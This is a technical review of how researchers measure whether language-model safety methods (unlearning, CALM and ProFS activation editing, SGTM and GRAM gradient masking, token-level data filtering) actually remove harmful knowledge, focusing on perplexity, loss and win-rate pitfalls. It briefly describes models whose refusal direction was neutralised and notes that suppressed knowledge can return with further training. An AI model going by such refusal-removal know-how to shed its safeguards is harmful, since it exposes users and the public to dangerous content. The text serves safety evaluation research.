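After gradient ascent, a high loss on harmful text is weak evidence of anything except that the optimisation worked. Loss on harmful text that the developers held back from training is a somewhat better measure, because it shows whether the effect extends to new examples. But it still can't rule out a broken model, since a model that predicts whitespace everywhere will also have a very high loss on held-back text.

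Likewise, high entropy on harmful text is poor evidence that a newer method worked if the method trains on entropy, and a low margin is poor evidence if it trains on the margin. A better test uses something the method did not optimise, such as the content of the model's answers or how closely the model resembles one never exposed to the text. Zhang and colleagues could detect that gradient ascent was failing because forget quality falls when a model overshoots, while the loss keeps rising.

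A measure can differ from the training objective and still reward overshooting. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ranked methods on TOFU by a combined score for high general ability, low probability of the forgotten answers and little overlap in wording with them. When the task was to forget 1% of the data, their method scored 0.808 and the never-exposed model only 0.655, although the two had almost the same general ability. The never-exposed model lost points because it could write plausible answers about facts it had never seen. Its answers shared ordinary phrasing with the correct ones, and it gave the correct answers a probability of 0.166, compared with 0.002 for the unlearned model.

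## CALM and ProFS: scoring harmful and safe answers side by side

One way to tell suppression from general damage is to compare a model's perplexity on a harmful answer with its perplexity on a safe answer to the same prompt. Damage raises both, whereas successful suppression should mainly raise perplexity on the harmful answer. Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, used this comparison to test CALM, which edits a model's activations as it runs, against an earlier method called ProFS. They found that perplexity on harmful answers hardly changes when a model loses its tendency to refuse, and that some of the highest values come from models that the editing has damaged.

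### How the two methods filter out harmful directions

Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. CALM and ProFS both assume that harmful content corresponds to a few directions in the space of these vectors. Projection removes the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction. If the harmful direction lies along the first coordinate, projection turns (3, 5, 2) into (0, 5, 2).

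Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, designed ProFS to reduce toxic language. They ran pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through a model and took the difference between the two activations in each pair. They then removed the part of each difference that lay along the average non-toxic activation, because that direction carries information about common words. Singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors, gave them the k main toxic directions v₁, …, v_k. ProFS finds these directions in the activations but applies the projection to the weights of the feedforward blocks in the middle and later layers:

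W_edited = (I − Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ) W_original

The output of the edited weights then has no component along the toxic directions. In GPT-2, the edit lowered the toxicity score from 48% to 27%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 29.7 to 32.5. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects common words, toxicity fell further, to 10%, but perplexity rose to 95 and the model wrote nonsense.

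CALM leaves the weights alone and changes only the output of the last layer. Belo and colleagues collected activations from harmful answers, from safe answers to the same prompts, and from ordinary answers to everyday prompts. They whitened these activations, which means transforming them so that the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They then rotated the space so that K harmful and K safe directions lined up with separate axes. Each time the model is about to choose a token, CALM sets the K harmful axes to zero and reverses the other transformations:

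x̃ = W⁻¹Q⁻¹PQW(x − μ) + μ

Here x is the activation, μ the average activation, W the whitening matrix, Q the rotation and P the matrix that zeroes the harmful axes. The model computes its next-token probabilities from x̃. In both methods, removing more directions makes the intervention stronger.

### The Unsafe Win Rate

For their main test, Belo and colleagues used a dataset they call Harmful Q&A, which pairs each harmful prompt with one compliant answer and one safe answer. They report the average perplexity of the harmful answers, which should be high, and of the safe answers, which should be low. They also report the Unsafe Win Rate, the percentage of prompts for which the harmful answer has the lower perplexity.

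Suppose a model has a perplexity of 5 on a harmful answer and 4 on the safe one. The safe answer wins the comparison because its perplexity is lower. If an edit raises these values to 50 and 60, the harmful answer wins, even though its perplexity has risen tenfold.

Perplexity averages over tokens, so the answer with the lower perplexity has the higher probability per token but may not be the more probable answer as a whole. For example, a 200-token harmful answer with a loss of 1.2 per token has lower perplexity than a 20-token refusal with a loss of 1.5 per token. But its total loss is 240 nats, compared with 30 for the refusal, so the model is far more likely to write that exact refusal.

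Ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) raises the concern that correcting this measure for length may leave it with little practical meaning, because it is unclear how to sample answers from length-corrected probabilities. According to *AMaPO* (2025), ranking accuracy predicts a model's performance only within a certain range of KL divergence, which is a reason to be careful with rankings from heavily edited models.

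Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, had already ranked harmful against benign sentences by perplexity. They scored 24 models on 6,541 sentences about 13 marginalised groups, using a Mann–Whitney statistic, which compares every harmful sentence with every benign one:

S = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ F(Xᵢ/tᵢ, Yⱼ/tⱼ)

X and Y are the perplexities of the n harmful and m benign sentences, and t is a sentence's toxicity rating from 1 to 5. F is 1 if the harmful sentence has the higher scaled perplexity, 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 is ideal, and 0.5 means no overall preference.

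Every model scored below 0.5 for every group, but dividing perplexity by toxicity exaggerates the problem. A harmful sentence rated 5 for toxicity has a higher scaled perplexity than a benign sentence rated 1 only if its original perplexity is more than five times as high. The GPT-2 models had average perplexities of about 39 on harmful sentences and 32 on benign ones, so before scaling, the harmful sentences were already slightly less probable. The Unsafe Win Rate doesn't use this scaling, and it compares only answers to the same prompt, so differences in topic matter less.

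### Removing refusal barely changes harmful perplexity

Belo and colleagues tested several versions of three model families. Instruct models are chat models with safety training. In the versions without refusal, other developers had neutralised the direction in the activations associated with refusing. The table shows the results on Harmful Q&A without CALM or ProFS.

| Model | Safe perplexity | Harmful perplexity | Unsafe Win Rate |
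|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, pretrained only | 5.25 | 3.92 | 78% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 3.90 | 5.85 | 22% |
| Llama 3 without refusal | 5.47 | 6.03 | 46% |
| Gemma 2, pretrained only | 4.35 | 3.94 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 Instruct | 3.66 | 6.36 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 without refusal | 6.67 | 6.62 | 51% |
| Phi-3 Instruct | 2.27 | 5.16 | 5% |
| Phi-3 without refusal | 9.32 | 6.12 | 75% |

If harmful perplexity measured willingness to comply, it should fall when refusal is gone. In all three families it is slightly higher instead, so on this measure alone the models that no longer refuse would look a little safer. The Unsafe Win Rate shows the expected change, and it does so because the safe answers have become less probable. (The Gemma comparison is less clean, since Belo and colleagues tested Gemma 2 Instruct in two sizes.)

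Chat training raised Llama 3's perplexity on harmful text from 3.92 to 5.85, a rise of 0.40 nats. Removing refusal did not reverse any of that rise, so most of it probably comes from other effects of chat training, such as a change in the style of answer the model predicts.

Averaging over a whole answer may explain why refusal has so little effect on perplexity. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes current safety training as often "shallow", meaning it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and *SAVeR²* (2026) starts from the same observation. Suppose safety training makes each of the first three tokens of a 200-token harmful answer 5 nats less probable. The model would be about 3 million times less likely to begin with those tokens, but the average loss would rise by only 0.075 nats and perplexity by 8%.

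Safe answers, by contrast, tend to follow a formula. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". A model that refuses in such a uniform way will probably also assign high probability to similar refusals in a dataset, and somewhat lower probability once it no longer refuses that way.

The models' own answers mostly support the Unsafe Win Rate over harmful perplexity. Belo and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to judge answers to the Harmful Q&A prompts. It labelled 60 of Llama 3 Instruct's answers harmless, compared with 27 for the version without refusal. Without refusal, the count also fell from 164 to 9 for Gemma 2 and from 411 to 43 for Phi-3. However, on 500 harmful instructions from another benchmark, AdvBench, the judge labelled 4 of Llama 3 Instruct's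 answers harmless, compared with 26 for the version without refusal, the opposite of the expected result.

A low Unsafe Win Rate is not evidence that a model has lost knowledge. When Belo and colleagues gave Llama 3 Instruct a prompt asking for safe behaviour, its rate fell from 22.4% to 18.0%. CALM without the prompt never brought the rate below 20.1% on that model. The prompt changed no weights, so it removed no knowledge. Harmful perplexity rose only from 5.85 to 6.10.

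The rate also depends heavily on the answers in the dataset. On Harmful Chat, a second dataset of whole conversations, the rate was 99.6% instead of 12% for Gemma 2 Instruct, and 3.4% instead of 22% for Llama 3 Instruct. Harmful perplexity also varies between datasets. Bach and colleagues' figure for a Llama 3 chat model on HEx-PHI was nearly 900 times the 5.85 here.

### Stronger filtering of Phi-3

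ProFS greatly increased Phi-3 Instruct's perplexity on harmful answers. The appendix includes a setting with 15 directions that the main results omit, and its other values match the main results.

| Directions removed | Safe perplexity | Harmful perplexity | Spread of harmful perplexity | Unsafe Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.27 | 5.16 | 2.6 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 16.34 | 60 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 5.00 | 32.02 | 159 | 2.4% |
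| 15 | 9.17 | 89.89 | 527 | 6.4% |
| 20 | 12.99 | 123.09 | 699 | 12.6% |

Removing the first five directions tripled harmful perplexity, raised safe perplexity by about half, and cut the Unsafe Win Rate to below 1%. Removing more directions kept raising harmful perplexity but also raised the Unsafe Win Rate. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 990 prompts, in which case the harmful answer won on 8 prompts with 5 directions removed and on 125 with 20 removed.

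Harmful perplexity and the Unsafe Win Rate can rise together because a few extreme answers dominate the average perplexity. With 20 directions removed, the spread (apparently the standard deviation) is 699, almost six times the average. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so a spread that large requires a small number of answers with perplexities in the thousands. The win rate counts each of them only once, however extreme. The safe answers also became less probable, and on many prompts their probability fell more than that of the harmful answers.

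The effect was much larger on Harmful Chat. Across the ProFS settings tested, Phi-3's harmful perplexity rose from 2.97 to 22.19, which would look like a sevenfold improvement if it were the only measure. But safe perplexity also rose, from 2.02 to 26.90, and the Unsafe Win Rate went from 0 to 82%.

The averages are also a poor way to judge which method is better. On Harmful Q&A, CALM gave Phi-3 a higher harmful perplexity with 20 directions removed than ProFS did with 5 removed (18.77 compared with 16.34). But at those settings, ProFS had a lower safe perplexity (3.47 compared with 3.82) and a much lower Unsafe Win Rate (0.8% compared with 4.3%).

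Some damage to safe answers may be unavoidable. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* that in the general, non-linear case, erasing harmful concepts from a model's representations necessarily degrades its benign functions. The amount of damage still varies greatly with the setting, as the Phi-3 results show.

### Gemma 2 and the missing values

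CALM's highest reported harmful perplexity was on Gemma 2 Instruct, where removing two directions raised the average from 6.36 to 79.05. The spread was 165, so extreme answers again account for much of that average. Safe perplexity rose from 3.66 to 7.11, and the Unsafe Win Rate fell from 12.1% to 5.9%. ProFS with 10 directions removed had an Unsafe Win Rate of 6.9% with a harmful perplexity of only 11.81. The two rates differ by about 10 prompts out of 990.

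With five or more directions removed, Belo and colleagues print dashes in place of both perplexities, meaning that each was above 150. For safe answers, 150 is about 40 times the original perplexity. The dashes don't show how far above 150 the values were, so readers can't tell how badly the model had deteriorated.

The appendix reports low Unsafe Win Rates for these settings, between 1.9% and 3.3%. A variant of CALM without the rotation step reached 0.1%, or a single prompt, again with both perplexities above 150. These rates show only that the model assigned even lower probability to the harmful answers than to the safe ones, not that it could still write a sensible answer of either kind.

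Belo and colleagues also had the edited models respond to the Harmful Q&A prompts, AdvBench's harmful instructions with and without the start of a harmful answer already supplied, and a set of provocative statements. For Gemma, they tested CALM only with one or two directions removed, so the settings with perplexities above 150 have no behavioural test. The table shows how many answers from Gemma 2 Instruct the judge labelled harmless.

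| Version | Harmful perplexity | Instructions with inserted start | Instructions | Harmful Q&A | Provocations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.36 | 34 | 28 | 164 | 65 |
| ProFS, 15 directions | 13.00 | 55 | 53 | 216 | 64 |
| CALM, 1 direction | 15.21 | 0 | 0 | 204 | 0 |
| CALM, 2 directions | 79.05 | 8 | 22 | 143 | 49 |

The version with a harmful perplexity of 79 gave fewer harmless answers than the original on all four sets. ProFS, with a harmful perplexity of 13, gave more than the original on three. The scores of zero harmless answers for CALM with one direction removed are strange, because Detoxify, a classifier of toxic language, flagged none of those answers as toxic. Unreadable output or a fault in the judging seem more likely than a model that gave only harmful answers without using toxic language.

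If the output was unreadable, the perplexities barely reflected it, since that version's perplexity on safe answers was only 5.69. When an evaluator scores a fixed answer, the model is given the correct earlier tokens at every step, so one bad prediction doesn't affect the next. When the model writes its own answer, its mistakes stay in the context and can lead to more.

Across the Llama and Phi-3 versions, CALM gave more harmless answers than the original model in 18 of 20 comparisons, but in only 5 of 12 for Gemma. Belo and colleagues appear to have counted the better CALM setting in each comparison, which favours their method where they tested two settings.

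The CALM researchers advise caution about both evaluators. Detoxify was trained mainly on social media comments and found little toxicity in most settings, while the judge model has biases and often labelled few answers harmless. In preliminary tests on some other models, CALM gave unusually high perplexity or unstable directions. The researchers suspect that the whitening step, which used about a million token activations from 10,000 phrases, needed more data. They tested only in English and leave overlapping harmful and harmless concepts to future work.

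### A point for the highest harmful perplexity

To compare CALM with ProFS, Belo and colleagues award three points per model: one for the lowest safe perplexity, one for the highest harmful perplexity and one for the lowest Unsafe Win Rate. On Harmful Q&A, CALM won 17 of the 24 points. The methods tied at four points each on the Unsafe Win Rate, so CALM's lead comes entirely from the two perplexity averages.

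A method can earn its points at different settings. CALM earned all three for Llama 3 Instruct, but no single edited model had all three properties. Safe perplexity was lowest (3.88) with one direction removed, the Unsafe Win Rate was lowest (20.1%) with five, and harmful perplexity was highest (8.81) with 20. With 20 directions removed, the Unsafe Win Rate was 25.4% in the main results and 22.4% in the appendix, neither of which improves on the unedited model's 22.4%.

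This helps a method with both very weak and very strong settings. CALM earned all seven of its points for safe perplexity by removing one or two directions, which changes the model least. Belo and colleagues never tested ProFS with fewer than five directions removed. All eight points for harmful perplexity went to the strongest setting for which they reported a value.

On Harmful Chat, the rule rewarded damage to the model, because ProFS won the harmful-perplexity point for Phi-3 Instruct with the setting that had raised the Unsafe Win Rate from 0 to 82%. The cut-off at 150 excludes worse cases but is arbitrary, since a harmful perplexity of 149 could win the point and 151 could not.

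Safe perplexity corrects for damage that affects both kinds of answer, and in that case it had risen to 13 times its original value. The Unsafe Win Rate corrects for a few extreme answers inflating the average. Choosing one setting per method in advance and reporting all three values for it would prevent a method from earning one point for a setting that leaves the model almost intact and another for a setting that badly damages it.

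Even then, a useless model could do well. A model that guesses uniformly has the same perplexity on every text, so no safe answer would have a higher perplexity than its harmful counterpart, and the Unsafe Win Rate would be a perfect 0%. Without its toxicity scaling, Hosseini and colleagues' statistic handles this case better, because it counts ties as half and would give 0.5. Safe perplexity would be high for the uniform guesser, but it could be low for a model that refuses every prompt, even a request for a recipe. Such a model could also have high perplexity on the harmful answers and an Unsafe Win Rate near zero. Detecting it requires ordinary prompts with ordinary answers. Belo and colleagues used such answers to build CALM's filter, but none of their three measures includes them.

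## Selective gradient masking: checking what a high loss is made of

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) steers harmful knowledge into a small part of the network during training, and developers can then delete that part. CALM and ProFS instead look for harmful directions in an already trained model. Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on Spanish and on biology and judged it mainly by loss. Deleting part of a network can raise the loss by itself, so they also checked what the increase consisted of.

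### How the method confines knowledge

Before training starts, the developer reserves some weights for harmful text. In the biology experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each feedforward block and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another.

When a batch of training text carries the harmful label, the whole network predicts it, but only the reserved weights learn from it. With plain gradient descent, the update would be

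θ_reserved ← θ_reserved − λ∇L

θ_other ← θ_other

where L is again the harmful loss and λ the step size. Most of the remaining text has no label and trains the whole network in the usual way. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on the data, so that a chosen kind of text changes only a chosen region of the network. Most of its masks use ones to let gradients through and zeros to block them. The method masks the gradients of activations, which carry the error signal from later layers back to earlier ones, so blocking them also disturbs the training of weights that the developer did not mean to touch. SGTM masks the gradients of the weights instead and leaves the error signal intact.

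On Wikipedia text, the original form of gradient routing finished training with losses that a model trained on filtered data reached after about 20% of its training.

### Spanish stories and Wikipedia biology

In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple children's stories in English and Spanish. The English stories came to 466 million tokens and their Spanish translations to 718 million. The Spanish count is higher because the tokenizer was built mainly for English and splits Spanish words into more pieces. The researchers hid some of the language labels to measure the effect, and compared the results with those of a never-exposed model trained only on the English stories.

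The biology experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier gave each article one main topic, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which were likely to contain much of the remaining biology. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so they saw more text on the remaining subjects.

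They measured the loss on three groups of held-out articles: biology, the three related fields, and general subjects such as culture, geography and history.

### Correcting the output scores before measuring

Zeroing weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some tokens, sometimes lower than a uniform guess would. Both models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a uniform guess has a loss of 10.8 nats. A model's loss on Spanish text could exceed that because the deletion lowered the logits of common Spanish words in every context, and that loss would be a poor measure of how much Spanish the model still knew.

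Shilov and colleagues therefore added a small correction, trained after the deletion, before they scored the models. It consists of one number per vocabulary token, called a bias, which is added to that token's logit. In terms of probabilities, the corrected value is

p′(x) = p(x) · exp(bₓ) / Σ p(y) · exp(b_y)

where the sum runs over all tokens y in the vocabulary. The bias bₓ is the same at every position in every text. It can make a word more common overall, but it holds no information about where the word belongs. The researchers chose the biases by minimising the harmful loss plus 100 times the benign loss. The heavy weight on benign loss stops the correction from buying better Spanish with worse English.

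Suppose a Spanish word makes up 1% of the harmful text and never occurs in the benign text, and the damaged model gives it a probability of 10⁻⁹ everywhere. Its loss is 20.7 nats each time it appears. The best bias for this word is about 11.5, which raises its probability to about 0.0001 and lowers its loss to 9.2. The loss on benign text rises by only 0.0001 nats per token. The model still can't predict when the word will appear, and its loss on the word is still high, but the bias has removed the part of the loss that came from the absurdly low probability.

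The correction has a much larger effect on a model that can still predict where the word belongs. Suppose the probability is 10⁻⁵ in places where the word fits and 10⁻¹³ everywhere else. The uncorrected loss where the word fits is 11.5 nats, worse than a uniform guess. Adding a bias of 16 to the word's logit raises the probability there to 0.99 and leaves it below one in a million elsewhere. The loss falls almost to zero because the suppression only shifted the logits by a constant and left the knowledge intact. A high calibrated loss rules out this shallow kind of suppression, but not knowledge that remains deeper in the weights without reaching the output.

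All the models in the main comparisons received the calibration, including those trained on filtered data. Fitting the calibration biases requires harmful text (here, Spanish), so even a model trained without Spanish learns roughly how often each Spanish token occurs during calibration. Its calibrated loss is therefore lower than the loss of a model that has never seen any Spanish. Calibrated losses can be compared with each other, but not with uncalibrated losses from other papers.

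### Which tokens produce the increase

A few extreme tokens can still dominate an average after this correction. Shilov and colleagues therefore plotted the distribution of calibrated losses over individual tokens in the biology articles for SGTM, both filters and an unfiltered model. SGTM had more tokens at moderately high losses and no long tail of extremely high losses. If outliers had caused its high average, it would have had such a tail, and the rest of its distribution would have mostly matched the other models'. The researchers conclude that biology knowledge had degraded widely.

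The distribution shows how many tokens became harder to predict but not which ones. A model that had become slightly worse at English would also have moderately higher losses on many tokens, so checking for this possibility requires looking at the words themselves.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, did this with a successor to SGTM. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each feedforward block for every sensitive subject, and removing a module is meant to remove the model's knowledge of its subject. They coloured the words of three technical sentences by how much the loss on each word had risen compared with an unfiltered model. The loss rose on words such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about a dormant herpes virus, and on "fission" and "scission" in one about nuclear physics, but hardly changed on grammatical words.

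Models trained on filtered data showed the same pattern, so this is roughly what to expect from a competent model that doesn't know a subject. Roland and colleagues chose the sentences to illustrate the effect, and three sentences can't show how common it is. The sparse pattern is consistent with the broad shift in the Wikipedia experiment, since an encyclopedia article on biology contains many specialist words. It also suggests a more precise test, in which the loss on specialist terms should rise about as much as in a never-exposed model while the loss on grammatical words stays the same.

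The pattern of losses over words can reveal damage to a model, but even a perfect result on that test would not show that the knowledge was removed. Roland and colleagues found the same concentration of high loss on specialist words after MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on harmful text as uncertain as possible. A little further training undid most of MaxEnt's effect, so the model still held the knowledge.

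### Comparing models at equal benign loss

A poorly trained model has a high loss on everything, including harmful text. Suppose one method ends with a loss of 2.8 on general articles and 3.6 on biology, and another ends with 3.0 and 3.8. If the first model also had losses of 3.0 and 3.8 earlier in its training, the second method's higher biology loss does not show better suppression, because stopping the first method early would have given the same result.

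Shilov and colleagues therefore recorded both losses at regular intervals during each training run and plotted one against the other, which gives a curve for each run. A reader can then compare the harmful losses of different methods at the same benign loss. One method does better than another if its harmful loss is higher at every benign loss.

In the Spanish experiment, 1% of the Spanish text had its labels hidden, so the filter missed it and the filtered model trained on it. At every level of English loss, the SGTM model had a higher Spanish loss than the filtered model, and by the end of training its Spanish loss was almost the same as that of a model never trained on Spanish. Its English ended up somewhat worse, about as good as the filtered model's was 80% of the way through training.

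On Wikipedia, SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filter at any given loss on general articles, and also at any given loss on the related fields. Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with military and warfare articles in place of biology and found much the same trends.

The choice of benign text affects how the filters compare. The strict filter gave a better trade-off than the weak one on general articles because it removed more of the biology hidden in neighbouring fields. The weak filter did better on those fields because the strict filter had removed them from the training data altogether. An evaluation on general articles alone would not have shown this drawback of the strict filter.

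A comparison at equal benign loss doesn't measure how much general performance a developer gives up by choosing SGTM over filtering. It compares a finished SGTM model with a filtered model partway through training, but a developer who chose filtering would normally finish the run and have the better general model. The unfinished models are also at a slight disadvantage, because training lowers the step size towards the end, which usually improves the loss.

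### What the method costs

Shilov and colleagues expressed each method's penalty in terms of computation. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, and fitted a curve relating computation to loss. From this curve, they read off how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match each method's loss. A penalty of 5% means that an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 95% of the computation. Rathi and Radford later used a similar conversion.

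| Method | Penalty on general articles | Penalty on related fields |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 5% | 38% |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% |

The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general articles as 5% in the main text and in the appendix, but as 6% at the end of the same appendix. It doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion.

The choice of baseline matters more. The filters have negative penalties because their models used the freed training time for general subjects and ended up better at them than the unfiltered model. A developer choosing between SGTM and a filter should compare the two directly. SGTM's general performance is equivalent to training the baseline with 0.95 times its computation, and the weak filter's to 1.10 times. By this measure, SGTM is about 14% below the weak filter and about 17% below the strict one. The training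 curves are consistent with this, since the weakly filtered model had come close to SGTM's final loss on general articles by step 8,500 of 9,689 (88% of training).

The 38% penalty on related fields is also substantial. Shilov and colleagues stress that it lies between the two filters' penalties, while the biology loss is higher than both filters' losses. SGTM therefore kept some medicine and chemistry material that the strict filter removed, and learned less biology from it than the weakly filtered model did. Some penalty is expected because biology helps with medicine, and even the weak filter, which removed no medicine, has a 7% penalty. Some of the rest may be damage from confining or deleting the weights, but we can't tell from the losses how much is due to that damage and how much to the missing biology.

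A developer might also want to keep the model from before the deletion for trusted users, such as medical researchers. In the standard setting, that model was already poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. The reserved part was evidently too small, or too isolated, to learn the subject well. Shilov and colleagues enlarged it and let biology text update a few more parts of the network, which cut the penalty before deletion to 30%. After deletion, the penalty was 88%, somewhat below the 95% with filtering.

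### Converting loss into token exposure

The main argument for SGTM over filtering is that it should better isolate what a model learns from harmful text that the labelling misses. A filtered model learns from that text as it does from any other. Under SGTM, the missed text could in principle update every weight, but Shilov and colleagues expected much of what the model learned from it to end up in the reserved weights. Once those weights specialise in Spanish, they contribute most to predicting it, so further Spanish text updates them most strongly. *Gradient Routing* had already conjectured this effect, known as absorption.

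The researchers measured how much knowledge escaped into the rest of the network by turning loss into an amount of text. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's Spanish loss. The result is a curve that gives the loss to expect after a given exposure. For an SGTM model, they found the point on the curve with the same loss, interpolating between the two nearest models, and divided:

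leakage = (Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens that the SGTM model saw)

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model had the same loss on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. A filtered model has a leakage of 100% by definition, because it learns from every token that the filter misses.

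This is easier to interpret than a loss because it measures how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to do as well, and it allows comparisons between models of different sizes. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more at every level of missing labels. If that trend continued, SGTM would tolerate labelling errors better as models grow, but the largest model in the series is tiny by current standards.

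The conversion works only for losses on the curve. The curve starts with the never-exposed model, at zero Spanish tokens, and falls as the number of tokens grows. If an SGTM model had a higher Spanish loss than the never-exposed model, no amount of Spanish would match it. Recording that result as zero leakage would hide the higher loss and make the removal look perfect.

Damage from the deletion can also distort results that do lie on the curve. Shilov and colleagues measured leakage without the bias correction, to keep the comparison across model sizes simple. If zeroing the reserved weights artificially raised the Spanish loss, the equivalent exposure would come out too low. Suppose ten times as much Spanish lowered an ordinary model's loss by 1 nat. Half a nat of artificial loss would then make a true exposure of 3 million tokens look like about 950,000. The true leakage in the example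 would be 2%, which is still small but three times the reported figure. Any general weakness in the SGTM model would also make the estimate too low, because the conversion does not match the models on English loss.

Shilov and colleagues had no such curve for biology because they did not know how much biology the articles on other topics contained. SGTM's biology loss was higher than that of both filtered models, as would be expected if SGTM was better at removing mislabelled biology. Without a model never exposed to biology for comparison, we can't tell whether some of the excess was overshoot.

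### How much depends on the labels

Shilov and colleagues also varied label quality in the Spanish experiment by changing the share of Spanish stories correctly labelled and the share of English stories mislabelled as Spanish. When they labelled every Spanish story correctly, SGTM had no clear advantage over filtering and did worse on English. Its advantage in Spanish loss was especially large when they correctly labelled between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories.

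To see why labelled data could be enough to guide the unlabelled data, the researchers measured how strongly each kind of text would update each part of a trained network without masking, relative to the size of that part's weights. Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights and English text mostly updated the ordinary weights, as the absorption account predicts. The fit is weaker when comparing the two languages' effects on the ordinary weights, which received updates of similar size from both even though little Spanish knowledge had leaked into them. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

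Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage for GRAM with real technical text. They trained models with 400 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and hid half of the labels. After deletion, the GRAM model predicted the four subjects as well as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training. The filtered model, which had learned from the unlabelled half, did as well as the unfiltered model at 85%. On general text, the figures were 96% for GRAM and 99% for the filtered model.

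The hidden labels in these tests do not resemble a real classifier's mistakes. A classifier tends to miss unusual documents, such as a dangerous procedure described in everyday language, and those may also be the documents that the reserved weights absorb least well. Roland and colleagues list errors that depend on a text's content as an open question. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat more realistic because its errors came from an actual classifier, but nobody knows how much biology that classifier missed.

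### From loss to dangerous capability

Shilov and colleagues' checks make it much less likely that a shallow shift in the logits, a few outliers or a weak model explains the high loss on biology. The researchers acknowledge that none of these checks tests whether the model could help someone do something dangerous. Biology made up nearly 4% of their training text, probably more than dangerous material would in practice. They warn that large models learn efficiently enough to pick up a capability from the few examples that slip through. They also expect that users could still supply the missing information in the prompt, as they can with models trained on filtered data.

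The successor, GRAM, was tested on larger models but has the same limitation. Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on GRAM, notes that the evaluations measured next-token prediction, not performance on real tasks. Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that, when they kept virology, the larger models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the deleted subjects, though they were still better at those subjects than the smaller models.

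## Token-level data filtering: turning loss into a compute figure

Data filtering leaves the finished network unedited, so there is less reason to suspect that a high loss comes from damage. But the size of the loss is still hard to interpret. If filtering raises the loss on medical text by one nat, the model may have missed a few specialist details or most of the subject. Rathi and Radford therefore estimated how much compute it would take to train a model without filtering until it predicted medical text equally badly, and then compared the result with exam scores and written answers.

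### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

Rathi and Radford trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They tried to keep the models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. They defined medicine as knowledge useful in a clinic, such as symptoms and treatments, along with virology and human physiology, but excluded public health and psychiatry.

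Document filtering removes every page that a classifier labels as medical. The classifier flagged 18% of the pages, but only about half the tokens on those pages were medical, so the filter removed a lot of harmless text. It also missed a lot of medical text, because about 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token.

Token filtering labels each token separately. To get the labels, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's activations into features that people can often interpret. They picked 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Tokens next to a labelled one needed only a weak activation, so that the label would cover a whole phrase like "insert the catheter". Running this procedure on all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier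 to predict its labels.

They then tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences intact but might let the model learn something from the medical words it reads. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

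To compare token and document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models at many filter settings, which removed between 3% and 50% of the training tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology than document-filtered ones.

### Cleaning the test texts

The test texts were research articles from PubMed for medicine, bioRxiv for biology, and arXiv and PhilPapers for general knowledge, including fields such as physics and philosophy.

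An article's source is only a rough guide to its subject. A PubMed article about hospital budgets would contain little that the filter was meant to suppress, so a filtered model might predict it as well as an unfiltered one. Including many such articles in the medical set would make filtering look weaker than it was. Medical articles in the other sets would make filtering look more damaging to benign knowledge. Rathi and Radford therefore used Claude Sonnet 4 to remove non-medical articles from the medical set and medical articles from the others. They then used their token labels to remove unrelated tokens from the remaining articles.

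Cleaning makes the loss more sensitive to medical knowledge, but it probably also raises perplexity, because medical terms are harder to predict than the ordinary words around them. Perplexities on the cleaned text and on complete PubMed articles are therefore not comparable.

### From loss to computation

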